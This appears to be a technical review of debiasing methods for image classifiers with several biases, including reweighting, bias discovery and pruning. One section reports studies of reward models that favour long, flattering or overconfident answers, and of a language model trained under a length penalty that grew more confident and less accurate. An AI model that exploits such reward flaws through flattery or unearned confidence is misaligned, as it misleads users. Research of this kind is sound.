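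These experiments also suggest that measuring how far the network's score moves when one attribute of an image is changed is a better test than accuracy gaps. In the cat and dog experiment, the score moved by 0.10 on average for biases that Alavi had removed and by 5.27 for the others. Counting changed predictions is less reliable. With eight biases, changing a single cue rarely altered a prediction because the other seven outweighed it, and this test detected no bias in three of five runs.

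Some evidence suggests that the weight a network gives each bias shifts when biases compete during training. *MiMu* (2025) compares networks trained on photographs with a background bias, a watermark bias or both. With both, performance was between the results for each bias alone, which *MiMu* attributes to less reliance on the background. If so, removing the watermark could restore some of that reliance. But this explanation is also inferred from accuracy, so it has the same ambiguity as the UrbanCars gaps.

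### Augmentation without bias labels

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also tested methods that change the training images without using bias labels. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels, gave the clearest case of a bias gaining weight. On UrbanCars it raised the background gap from 15.3 points to 45.0 and reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8. Unlike the label-based methods, it also made the both-cues gap worse, from 69.2 to 86.5. The same rough estimate as before puts the background's contribution at 1.3, up from 0.8, an increase that the loss of support from the object cue can't explain.

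Another augmentation, CF+F, trains on images in which random noise replaces everything outside a box around the car. It eliminated the object gap and cut the both-cues gap to 19.4 points. Li, Evtimov and colleagues count it among the methods that amplify a bias because the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0 points. That increase is too small to justify rejecting a method that helps so much on the hardest images.

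Methods that guess bias labels also widened one of the two gaps in most cases. Li, Evtimov and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate output layer for each kind of augmentation. It reduced all three gaps.

### A watermark bias in ImageNet

ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains a bias that nobody added deliberately. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 classified 48% of those images correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

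To measure how much models use the watermark, Li, Evtimov and colleagues created ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation image. It repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and many of its new errors were predictions of "carton". Its accuracy on the carton class rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by an average of 26.7. Watermarks with other text or in other scripts also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, but by at most 12 points.

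They then retrained ResNet-50's last layer with augmentations that each target one bias. Watermark augmentation adds random characters, texture augmentation repaints the image in the style of a painting, and background augmentation pastes the object onto another background. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when each cue was changed, and how much its accuracy on cartons rose with the watermark.

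| Augmentation | Loss from watermark | Carton gain from watermark | Loss from new texture | Loss from new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Li, Evtimov and colleagues interpret this as another case of whack-a-mole, because the texture and background augmentations each raised the carton gain. A plausible explanation is that repainting an image leaves the watermark's outline visible and sometimes makes it stand out more, while a new background doesn't cover a watermark that lies across the object.

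But the ImageNet validation set has only 50 cartons, so the rise from 30 to 36 points comes from three images. The other increases are half a point or less. Training the whole network on repainted images produced larger increases, from 40 to 52 points in the carton gain and from 5.5 to 7.8 points in the loss from a new background. But it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 76% to 60% and reduced the overall loss from the watermark. The ImageNet results therefore show that fixing one bias leaves the others in place, but they are weak evidence that the others grow.

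Larger pretrained models of the time gave mixed results. SWAG, for example, was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. One version with only a new final layer lost 10.4 points when the background changed, compared with 5.4 for the same type of network trained on ImageNet alone. Li, Evtimov and colleagues also tested a version with all its layers finetuned on ImageNet, which lost 4.4 points. Both versions were pretrained on the same data, so how the classifier is fitted evidently matters as much as the pretraining data.

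Without training on ImageNet, CLIP did at least as well on every measure as a comparable network trained on ImageNet, but adding the watermark still raised its carton accuracy by 12 points. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web dataset used to train some versions of CLIP, so more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have helped. These results compare different models rather than one model before and after a fix, so a larger gap in one model doesn't show that pretraining strengthened a bias.

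### Reward models with several biases

Reward models used to train language models tend to favour long, confident or flattering answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Corrections for these biases have so far shown modest side effects when tested on a fixed set of answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five biases in four reward models. They rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and counted how often a model preferred the rewritten version. They then finetuned the models on examples in which the rewritten answer was worse.

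Treating length, jargon and vagueness together reduced all three preferences:

| Bias | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | – |

The score on a general test of reward models fell by about 0.9%. The separate fixes for lists and flattery did less well. Disagreement with human judges rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 points for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues blame overcorrection, but the confidence intervals are wide and include zero. Each increase was measured on the bias that the fix targeted, so neither shows one bias replacing another.

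Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several of these models overcorrected, penalising length so much that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. To correct each bias, Fein and colleagues found the corresponding direction in a model's internal activations and subtracted it. This reduced the biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, the preference for answers in certain positions. Applying all three corrections at once lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

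Flattery was harder to remove. Even when the reward models could identify the correct answer by themselves, they favored a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without other losses, such as less agreement with users who were right.

A reward model's preferences on a fixed set of answers don't determine what a language model will learn from it, because training produces new answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small Llama model with a reward model that ranks among the best. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token, or piece of a word, in the answer. They ran the training four times each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

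| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| how well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and any change in flattery wasn't statistically significant. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

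Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. But the penalty was a separate term, so, as in the linear score, no other weight changed, and the reward model rewarded confidence exactly as much as before. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and which reward models score as a lack of confidence. The side effect is real under either explanation, and correcting the reward model for confidence alone might not remove it.

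They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful fix from one that shifts the problem to another bias, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof pairs four different starting language models with the same reward model, fix and test answers, so every such score is identical in all four cases. Yet training succeeds with one starting model and produces side effects or lower quality with the other three.

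They therefore recommend training with the corrected reward, or using it to pick the best of many generated answers, and then measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in the results. They suggest doing this with two or more starting models. None of the 30 published works on fixes that they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias.

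## Looking for biases that nobody has labelled

On UrbanCars, the methods that came closest to closing all three gaps relied on knowing both biases in advance. When nobody knows the biases, a method has to infer them from how a network trains or where it fails. This can work well for a single bias, but when there are two, many methods find one and miss the other. On Multi-Color MNIST, even the best method below misreads more than four in five digits when neither colour is the one usually paired with the digit.

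### How Learning from Failure works

LfF is based on the order in which networks learn. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained a network to read digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit. On test images without this match, it was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the bias. A network trained to name the colour instead was almost perfect, even though the digit was now as misleading as the colour had been. The bias did harm only when it was easier to learn than the intended feature. In those cases, the loss on aligned images soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and fell only later.

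LfF uses this delay to find the conflicting images. It trains two networks side by side on the same batches.

1. The first network learns to be biased. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each image's influence on training by p^q. If q is 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 gets three times the multiplier of an image with p = 0.1. Easy images count for more, which reinforces whatever the network learned first.
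2. The second network is the one to keep. It uses the usual loss, with each image weighted by B/(B + D), where B is the first network's loss on the image and D is the second network's.

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 99% for an aligned digit and 1% for a conflicting one, while the second network gives 70% and 20%. The weights are then about 0.03 and 0.74, so the conflicting digit counts roughly 27 times as much as the aligned one.

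When colour was the only bias and matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, LfF raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. GroupDRO used bias labels but reached only 59.7%.

### Why LfF misses the second colour

On Multi-Color MNIST, the biased network learns the left colour and almost nothing else. *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network's accuracy was 98.8% on aligned-conflicting images, where only the right colour is wrong, and 3.2% on conflicting-aligned images, where only the left colour is wrong.

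LfF therefore gives high weights to the 600 or so training images in which the left colour is wrong, but in about 570 of them the right colour still gives the answer. The 3,000 or so images in which the right colour is wrong could stop the second network from relying on it. But the biased network classifies almost all of these correctly by using the left colour, so LfF gives high weights to only about 30 of them and low weights to the rest.

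The second network's scores on the same two groups, 4.7% and 98.6%, are nearly the reverse of the biased network's.

### Different biases after one epoch and two

JTT and EIIL (Environment Inference for Invariant Learning) also start from a briefly trained network, so the examples or groups they pick out depend on when that training stops. JTT treats the network's errors as the conflicting examples. EIIL instead tries to split the training data into two groups in which the network's rule works as differently as possible, then trains a new model to find a rule that works in both.

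Li, Evtimov and colleagues tracked what a plainly trained network was using on UrbanCars by comparing its predictions on unskewed validation images with the labels for the background, the object and the car. After one epoch, or one pass through the training data, the predictions matched the background label 82.6% of the time and the object label 60.6%, where chance is 50%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The match with the car label rose only from about 55% to 63%.

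They then ran JTT and EIIL with guesses taken after one epoch and after two. Each gap is again the drop from ordinary accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Both-cues gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
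| JTT, two epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 |

Guesses taken after one epoch reduced the background gap but widened the object gap, while guesses taken after two epochs reduced the object gap but widened the background gap. Li, Evtimov and colleagues conclude that no single moment in training reveals both biases. The results support this, but the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't show why only the object gap shrank with guesses taken after two epochs, when the network was using the two cues about equally.

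All versions of LfF, JTT and EIIL reduced the both-cues gap, so partial guesses about the biases still helped on the hardest images. On ImageNet, however, LfF, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN all increased the accuracy drop caused by the watermark, from 25.4 points to between 26.2 and 33.5.

### Searching again as the classifier changes

DebiAN (Debiasing Alternate Networks), which Li and colleagues introduced together with Multi-Color MNIST, repeats the search throughout training. It alternates between two networks, a discoverer and a classifier.

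The discoverer assigns each image with a given label a probability of belonging to the first of two groups. The split is meant to maximize the difference between the groups in the classifier's average confidence in the correct label. If the label is "woman", for example, the discoverer might separate long hair from short hair because the classifier has lower confidence for women with short hair. A penalty for uneven groups prevents it from putting every image in the same group.

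The classifier then trains with each image weighted by one plus the probability that the image belongs to the group the classifier does worse on. Each network trains on its own batch of images while the other stays fixed. Once the classifier relies less on one colour, another split can show a larger difference, and the discoverer can switch to that split.

Park and colleagues also changed how the biased network learns. They found that networks trained on biased data have more redundant internal features, which rise and fall together. Their low-rank regularisation rewards this redundancy, making the network less able to represent anything beyond the easiest cues. They then train a second network, giving 50 times the weight to images that the biased network gets wrong.

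The biased network now picked up both colours. Its accuracy on aligned-conflicting images was 41.6%, compared with 98.8% for LfF's biased network. The final classifiers scored as follows on Multi-Color MNIST:

| Group | Plain training | LfF | EIIL | DebiAN | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned-aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| aligned-conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 97.0% |
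| conflicting-aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% | 70.8% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| conflicting-conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| average | 57.4% | 52.0% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

DebiAN and low-rank regularisation avoid LfF's collapse, but most of their gain is on images where the right-hand colour still indicates the correct class. When both colours indicate the wrong class, their accuracy is only slightly above the 10% expected from random guessing.

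DebiAN's weights may be part of the reason. They range from one to two, so even a perfect discoverer could only double an image's influence, whereas weighting the four groups equally would require some images to have nearly 1,900 times the weight of others. The required ratio is 361 to one in UrbanCars, where DebiAN barely differed from plain training. But DebiAN made a large gain on conflicting-aligned digits despite the same limit, so the weights can't be the whole explanation.

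Results on photographs were mixed too. In gender classification on CelebA, DebiAN raised worst-group accuracy for the lipstick bias from 53.9% to 61.7%, while LfF reached 55.3%. The discoverer also found biases that few people would think to label. The gender classifier was less confident about women when less of their hair was visible, and a scene classifier did worse on bedrooms with twin beds and on outdoor restaurants.

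Low-rank regularisation found conflicting images less reliably in photographs than in digits. With a single planted colour, it found 96% of the conflicting digits, while the errors of a plainly trained network included 20% of them. On the Waterbirds photographs, it found 55% of the conflicting images, and only 55% of the images it flagged were conflicting.

### Ranking images by when the network learns them

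*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) deals with the changing order of biases by removing images as the network learns them. In its example, cows usually appear on grass in daylight and camels usually appear in the desert at night. A network first learns to use the background. If the images it has learned are then removed, it learns to use the lighting, and only then the animals.

*Sebra* ranks training images by when the network learns them. Once the network's confidence in an image's label passes a threshold, the image gets a rank and drops out of training. The easier remaining images get more weight, so that the network finishes learning one cue before it starts on the next. A second stage trains a classifier to represent each image similarly to later-ranked images, which should contain fewer misleading cues, and differently from images of the same rank.

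On UrbanCars, Kappiyath and colleagues report an average improvement of 10% over the best earlier methods that use no bias labels. This average doesn't show whether reliance on the background and on the object both fell.

The ranking assumes that an image is hard to learn because it lacks spurious cues. Blur and wrong labels also make images hard to learn, so the hardest images in the ranking probably include some that are blurred or mislabelled.

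### Naming the biases

A set of weights doesn't tell anyone what the bias is. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, try to describe the groups of images on which a classifier does badly. Their method, DIM, works on one class at a time:

1. CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, which serves as its position in a space of visual features.
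2. DIM finds the direction in this space that best tracks the classifier's behaviour, such as its loss and whether it was right. It subtracts that direction and repeats the search to find the next one.
3. Each validation image joins the subgroup whose direction it matches best, and the subgroups with the lowest accuracy count as weak.
4. DIM retrieves captioned web images that match each weak direction, and a language model summarises the captions.

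Zhang and colleagues tested this on classes with known subclasses. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, the class "aquatic mammals" consists of beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. A classifier trained only on the broad classes got 54.6% of aquatic mammals right overall, but 34% of beavers and 37% of whales.

DIM found 57.5% of the weak subgroups in CIFAR-100 and 61.5% in Breeds, a set of 13 classes with ten subgroups each. The best earlier method found 45.0% and 46.1%. These figures come closest to measuring how complete a search is, and they are not high. Picking two of the five subgroups in a CIFAR-100 class at random would find, on average, 40% of the two weakest. Zhang and colleagues also gave DIM the correct number of subgroups, which a practitioner wouldn't know. A weak subgroup is also not necessarily evidence of a shortcut, since a classifier may fail on beavers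 because they are hard to classify.

Adding outside images that matched the weak directions raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 24.8% to 35.6% in CIFAR-100 and from 52.4% to 72.5% in Breeds. Choosing the images with an earlier method that finds only one weak direction per class raised it nearly as much, to 33.7% and 71.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more images rather than from finding several subgroups.

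*BiasEdit* looks for biases in the data instead of in the classifier's errors. A vision-language model lists keywords for every image. For each label, *BiasEdit* keeps the keywords that make the label more likely and picks the one with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the keyword reduces uncertainty about the label. An image editor then changes either the bias or the label's attribute, for example by turning a young woman into a young man or into an old woman. A classifier trains on the original and edited images together.

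*BiasEdit* can create images that conflict with a bias even when the training data contain none, a case in which reweighting is useless. When every training digit had its usual colour, it raised accuracy on digits with conflicting colours from 0.6% to 91.3%.

The test with two biases used a version of CelebA in which smiling people were mostly young and female, and unsmiling people were mostly older and male. The top two keywords were "female" and "young" for smiling, and "male" and "middle-aged" for not smiling.

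| Method | Accuracy on data skewed like the training set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| plain training | 96.6% | 46.9% |
| LfF | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| DFA (swaps features between images) | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| *BiasEdit* | 96.5% | 63.4% |

*BiasEdit* had the highest worst-group accuracy of the nine methods compared and lost almost no ordinary accuracy. But it normally keeps one keyword per label, and in this comparison it kept two, the same as the number of biases the researchers had built in.

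The number of keywords is also a poor guide to the number of biases. In a set of faces labelled young or old, the top three keywords for "old" were "man", "suit" and "tie", which probably all reflect gender. For digits with a single planted colour, the lists for 0 and 1 included "circle" and "thin". Those words describe the shapes of the digits, so editing them away would remove the feature the classifier is supposed to use.

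### Why data alone can't identify a bias

The "circle" mistake reflects a limit on every method in this section. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that images and labels alone can't determine which features are spurious. They illustrate this with data in which each image has one of two shapes and one of two colours:

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
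| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

The label may be meant to describe the shape and be wrong a quarter of the time. The colour is then a bias that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Or the label may be meant to describe the colour and be wrong 15% of the time. The shape is then a bias that matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Both processes produce exactly this table. An algorithm that sees only the combined data must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. Their theorem shows that, for data from several sources in general, a different process with different intended features could always have produced the same data.

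Lin and colleagues built both versions with coloured digits and tested on images in which the bias usually pointed to the wrong label. EIIL scored 67.2% when shape was the intended feature and 17.8% when colour was, while LfF scored 21.2% and 74.2%. A method given the source of each training image scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Source information helps because only the intended feature keeps the same relationship with the label across sources.

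Every method that finds biases without labels therefore depends on an assumption. LfF assumes that the network learns biases first, and *BiasEdit* assumes that the most informative keyword is a bias once the label's own name is excluded. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, object that treating simple features as spurious fails as soon as the task is to name the colour. They assume instead that biased data leave the minority examples of a class far from the class average in the network's feature space. In their model, this identifies the minority when

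(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

where ρ is the share of aligned examples and B is the strength of the bias relative to the intended feature. If 95% of examples are aligned, the bias has to be at least 5% stronger than the intended feature. A weaker second bias could go unnoticed, even if it would matter once the first was gone.

Extra information can replace some of these assumptions. Lin and colleagues suggest using facts that often come with the data, such as when or where someone took a picture. If the link between a feature and the label changes from one hospital or year to another, the feature is suspect. This test will miss a bias that is equally strong everywhere.

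### Checking whether the list is complete enough

Failing to find more biases is weak evidence that none are left. On Multi-Color MNIST, DebiAN's discoverer gradually fell to chance at identifying the images that broke each colour's usual link to the digit. Li and colleagues interpret this as the classifier becoming less biased, but the classifier still misread 84% of the digits when both colours broke that link.

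A better test is to plant a bias and see whether the search finds it. A practitioner could add a faint border to 95% of the training images of one class, retrain the model and rerun the whole search. It makes sense to try several strengths, including some weaker than the strongest bias already on the list, because weak biases are the most likely to be masked. If the search misses the border, it could also be missing real biases of similar strength. Finding the border is only modest reassurance, since real biases may be harder to see or describe.

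The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many biases both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals they catch twice. If one search finds six biases, another finds five and three are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The two searches have found eight biases between them, so about two are probably missing. This works only if the searches are largely independent. LfF and JTT both look for what a network learns first, so they will tend to miss the same biases and make the list look more complete than it is. Pairing one of them with a keyword search, or with people looking through the model's errors, would be better.

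Someone who knows the task should then go through the list, merge entries such as "suit" and "tie" that describe the same bias, and remove real features such as "circle". The search is worth repeating on the new model after the biases left on the list have been treated, because a bias they had masked may only then cause errors.

The list of biases doesn't have to be complete before anyone acts on it, because fixing one bias often helps on the hardest images even when others remain. It matters more that the treated model does better on data that wasn't used in the search, preferably from another source. Li and colleagues ran such a test by training scene classifiers on one collection of photographs and testing them on another. Classifiers with plain training scored 79.3%. DebiAN raised the score to 80.0%, but LfF lowered it to 71.1%.

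## Pruning away the units that carry bias

After their experiments with text, Serrano and colleagues suggested that methods may have to act on the model instead of reweighting its training data. Pruning does this by switching off part of a trained network. When the data contain one planted colour, pruning alone can remove most of the errors. With two planted colours, the best-documented pruning method does worse than guessing when both colours point to the wrong answer. Further training raises it slightly above that level.

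### Evidence that a less biased subnetwork exists

The idea comes from Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They trained a network on digits whose colours strongly predicted their labels, then searched it for a subnetwork that recognised the digits without using colour. They found one, but their search used data distributed like the test images, in which colour was no longer a clue. The method they proposed for practical use doesn't need such data, but it retrains the subnetwork after finding it.

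*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained only the last layer of a network that sorted coloured digits into five classes. When colour matched the class in fewer than 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy came close to that of a network trained without the bias. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have represented the shapes of the digits.

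Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues went further in *Debiasing surgeon* and left every remaining weight as it was. Their method, Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW), gives each weight a gate m and multiplies the weight by

1 if m ≥ 0, or 2σ(m/τ) if m < 0

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. A gate of −1 keeps 54% of the weight at a temperature of 1 but less than 0.01% at a temperature of 0.1, so by the end of the search each weight is either kept in full or removed.

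An auxiliary classifier predicts the colour from the network's last internal layer. FFW adjusts the gates to keep the error on digits low and make these predictions uninformative.

On BiasedMNIST with a 99% match between colour and digit, FFW raised digit accuracy from 88.5% to 97.8% by removing 46% of the weights. The auxiliary classifier's accuracy at predicting colour fell from 98.5% to 15.7%, where chance is 10%. Removing whole units instead of single weights worked almost as well, at 97.6%. But when Nahon and colleagues made the penalty for colour information 20 times stronger, digit accuracy fell to 23.3%.

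The gates evidently brought out something the weights had already learned, rather than learning to read digits from the unbiased data. Choosing gates is itself a form of training, so the second explanation was possible in principle, but Nahon and colleagues found evidence against it when they ran the same search on networks at earlier stages of training. In networks trained for half an epoch or less, the search found no subnetwork that did better than chance. After ten epochs, it found one with 46.4% accuracy inside a network that scored 16.7%.

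FFW needs unbiased data, which limits its practical value because anyone who has such data could also train on it. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran FFW on the biased training set, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.6%. *Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2023) had already argued that standard pruning leaves a gap in generalisation, and that the search for a debiased subnetwork needs examples that conflict with the bias.

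### How BISE works

BISE (Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction), from De Moura Matos and colleagues, searches with the biased training set and compensates with group weights. It needs bias labels and works as follows:

1. Freeze the weights of a plainly trained network and give each unit a gate m, which starts at zero. A unit works normally if its gate is zero or higher, and outputs zero if its gate is negative. The network for Multi-Color MNIST has 256,510 weights but only 300 gates.
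2. Attach an auxiliary classifier to the last internal layer and train it for 50 epochs to predict the bias label. Multi-Color MNIST needs two of these, one for each colour.
3. On each batch, adjust the gates to reduce the loss given below.
4. On the same batch, update the auxiliary classifier, so that it keeps track of whatever bias information is left.
5. Every ten epochs, halve the temperature and train the auxiliary classifier for another 50 epochs.
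6. Stop when the temperature drops below 0.001, which takes ten halvings, or 100 epochs. Remove every unit with a negative gate.

The loss for the gates is

reweighted classification loss + γ × I(predicted bias, true bias)

The first term uses the group weights described earlier. The second is the mutual information between the auxiliary classifier's prediction and the bias label, weighted by γ = 1. BISE computes the second term only on conflicting examples, because colour and digit go together in aligned ones, and removing information about one would also remove information about the other.

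If the auxiliary classifier were perfect, the second term would be an upper limit on the bias information that the main classifier could use. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this.

BISE uses a temperature because an on-off gate has no slope for training to follow. It updates each gate using the slope of σ(m/τ) instead. As the temperature falls, this slope shrinks to almost nothing for gates far from zero, which fixes the decision on those units, while gates close to zero can still change.

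De Moura Matos and colleagues tested the two terms separately on BiasedMNIST with a 99% match. BISE scored 96.1% with both, 96.0% without the auxiliary classifier and 91.1% without the reweighting. So the reweighting provides nearly all the benefit, while the auxiliary classifier mainly makes the subnetwork smaller. BISE therefore depends on the same rare examples as ordinary reweighting.

The subnetwork also still contains information about the background colour. A new classifier attached to its last internal layer predicted the colour correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the original network. The subnetwork is therefore less dependent on colour but not free of bias. The choice of units to remove still matters, because removing random units, or those with the smallest weights, never improved on the original network.

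### Results with one colour

The table shows accuracy on unbiased BiasedMNIST test images. For the last column, De Moura Matos and colleagues trained the remaining weights for another 50 epochs on the biased data, using the reweighted loss.

| Training images with matching colour | Plain training | BISE | BISE and finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
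| 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| 99.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% |

In the first three rows, pruning alone removes more than half of the errors. These results do use some unbiased data, because De Moura Matos and colleagues picked the best set of gates on an unbiased validation set. Using the final gates instead makes little difference in the first row, which still reaches 95.7%, but it lowers worst-group accuracy for the toxic comments in CivilComments from 80.4% to 67.9%.

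BISE can also use pseudo-labels from a network trained for one epoch. With a 99% match, these gave 95.8%, almost as good as real bias labels. De Moura Matos and colleagues tried this only with single biases. With two colours, it would probably miss the right one, as LfF did.

### Results with two colours

On Multi-Color MNIST, both methods do much worse. The BISE results use the final gates, with no selection on validation data.

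| Group | Plain training | BISE | BISE and finetuning | FFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned-aligned | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| aligned-conflicting | 97.2% | 88.8% | 97.5% | 35.2% |
| conflicting-aligned | 30.3% | 44.5% | 71.1% | 39.9% |
| conflicting-conflicting | 5.2% | 7.7% | 13.7% | 35.9% |
| average | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% | 36.4% |

After pruning with BISE, the network classifies 7.7% of the double-conflicting digits correctly, still below the 10% expected from guessing. Finetuning raises its accuracy to 13.7%, which is above chance but still low.

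The average does not show this. It rises by 12.4 points from plain training to the finetuned subnetwork, but about four fifths of that gain comes from the conflicting-aligned group, where the right-hand colour still gives the answer.

Pruning and finetuning also affect the two colours differently. Under plain training, accuracy is 81 points higher when the left colour matches the digit than when it doesn't, averaged over the right colour. Pruning cuts this gap to 68 points and finetuning to 56. The corresponding gap for the right colour grows from 14 points to 24 and then 30. As with UrbanCars, this increase doesn't show that the network gives the right colour more weight.

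De Moura Matos and colleagues name interacting biases as a limitation of their method. They write that the pruned subnetworks struggle to separate the biases' contributions, "with retraining emerging as the only viable path to robustness". Their results support the claim that the subnetworks struggle, but one dataset and one small network can't justify the claim that only retraining works, and at 13.7% the finetuned subnetwork isn't robust either.

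### Equal but low accuracy

The subnetwork found by FFW has an accuracy between 34.6% and 39.9% in every group, so its accuracy depends little on whether the colours match the digit. The search for this subnetwork used data in which neither colour predicted the digit, and it penalised any remaining colour information. An auxiliary classifier's accuracy in predicting the left colour fell from 96.4% to 20.3%, and its accuracy for the right colour fell from 64.7% to 16.6%.

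Equal accuracy shows that a model doesn't depend on the biases, but not that it can do the task. A model that guessed at random would also have equal accuracy, at 10%. FFW's subnetwork is more accurate than that, so it uses the digits' shapes, but it misclassifies nearly two thirds of the digits.

It isn't clear why the level is so low. The original network may have learned little about shapes, or the penalty may have removed shape information along with the colours, as it did on BiasedMNIST when it was too strong. Nahon and colleagues used the same penalty strength for all their main experiments and tested other strengths only with one colour.

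Whether FFW or BISE did better depends on the measure. De Moura Matos and colleagues point out that BISE has the higher unbiased accuracy, 60.3% against 36.4%, but plain training also beats FFW on that measure. FFW has the higher worst-group accuracy, 34.6% against 7.7%. If both colours were random, about four in five images would contradict both, and FFW would be the better choice, with about 36% of all images right compared with about 19% for BISE. On images skewed like the training set, FFW would get about 35% right and plain training about 99%.

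### When the network has not learned the task

Pruning can only keep what a network has already learned. When colour matches the digit in 99.9% of training images, a network trained the standard way performs at chance, and BISE raises its accuracy only to 15.7%. FFW reaches only 22.3%, even with unbiased data to guide the search. De Moura Matos and colleagues suggest that a good subnetwork may not exist in this case.

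*Agree to Disagree* (2022) supports this with a different dataset, in which the spurious feature perfectly predicted the label during training. The subnetworks found by Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues' method were no better than random, because the network had learned to ignore the intended feature completely.

According to *Debiasing surgeon*, a method that trains the whole network with bias labels reached 94.0% on BiasedMNIST at the same 99.9% ratio. The 60 or so images with an unusual colour were therefore enough to learn from, but plain training hadn't made use of them.

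Multi-Color MNIST may be closer to this case than one would expect from its ratios of 99% and 95%. Only about 30 of its training images contradict both colours, half as many as contradict the single colour in BiasedMNIST at 99.9%. But about 3,500 others contradict one of the two colours, and these push the network somewhat towards learning shapes. Nobody has measured how much this network learns about shapes, so the comparison is tentative.

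### Units that respond to several cues

The network may instead have learned the shapes in units that also respond to colour. A gate can only keep or remove a unit as a whole. Suppose a network has three units and adds up their outputs:

- unit 1 = shape + left colour
- unit 2 = shape + right colour
- unit 3 = left colour + right colour

| Units kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 × shape + 2 × left + 2 × right |
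| 1 and 2 | 2 × shape + left + right |
| 1 and 3 | shape + 2 × left + right |
| 2 and 3 | shape + left + 2 × right |
| 1 | shape + left |
| 2 | shape + right |
| 3 | left + right |

No choice of units leaves the shape alone. Keeping only unit 2 removes the left colour completely but leaves the right colour as strong as the shape. Finetuning can change the weights, however, and if unit 3 counts negatively, the score becomes

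unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 = 2 × shape

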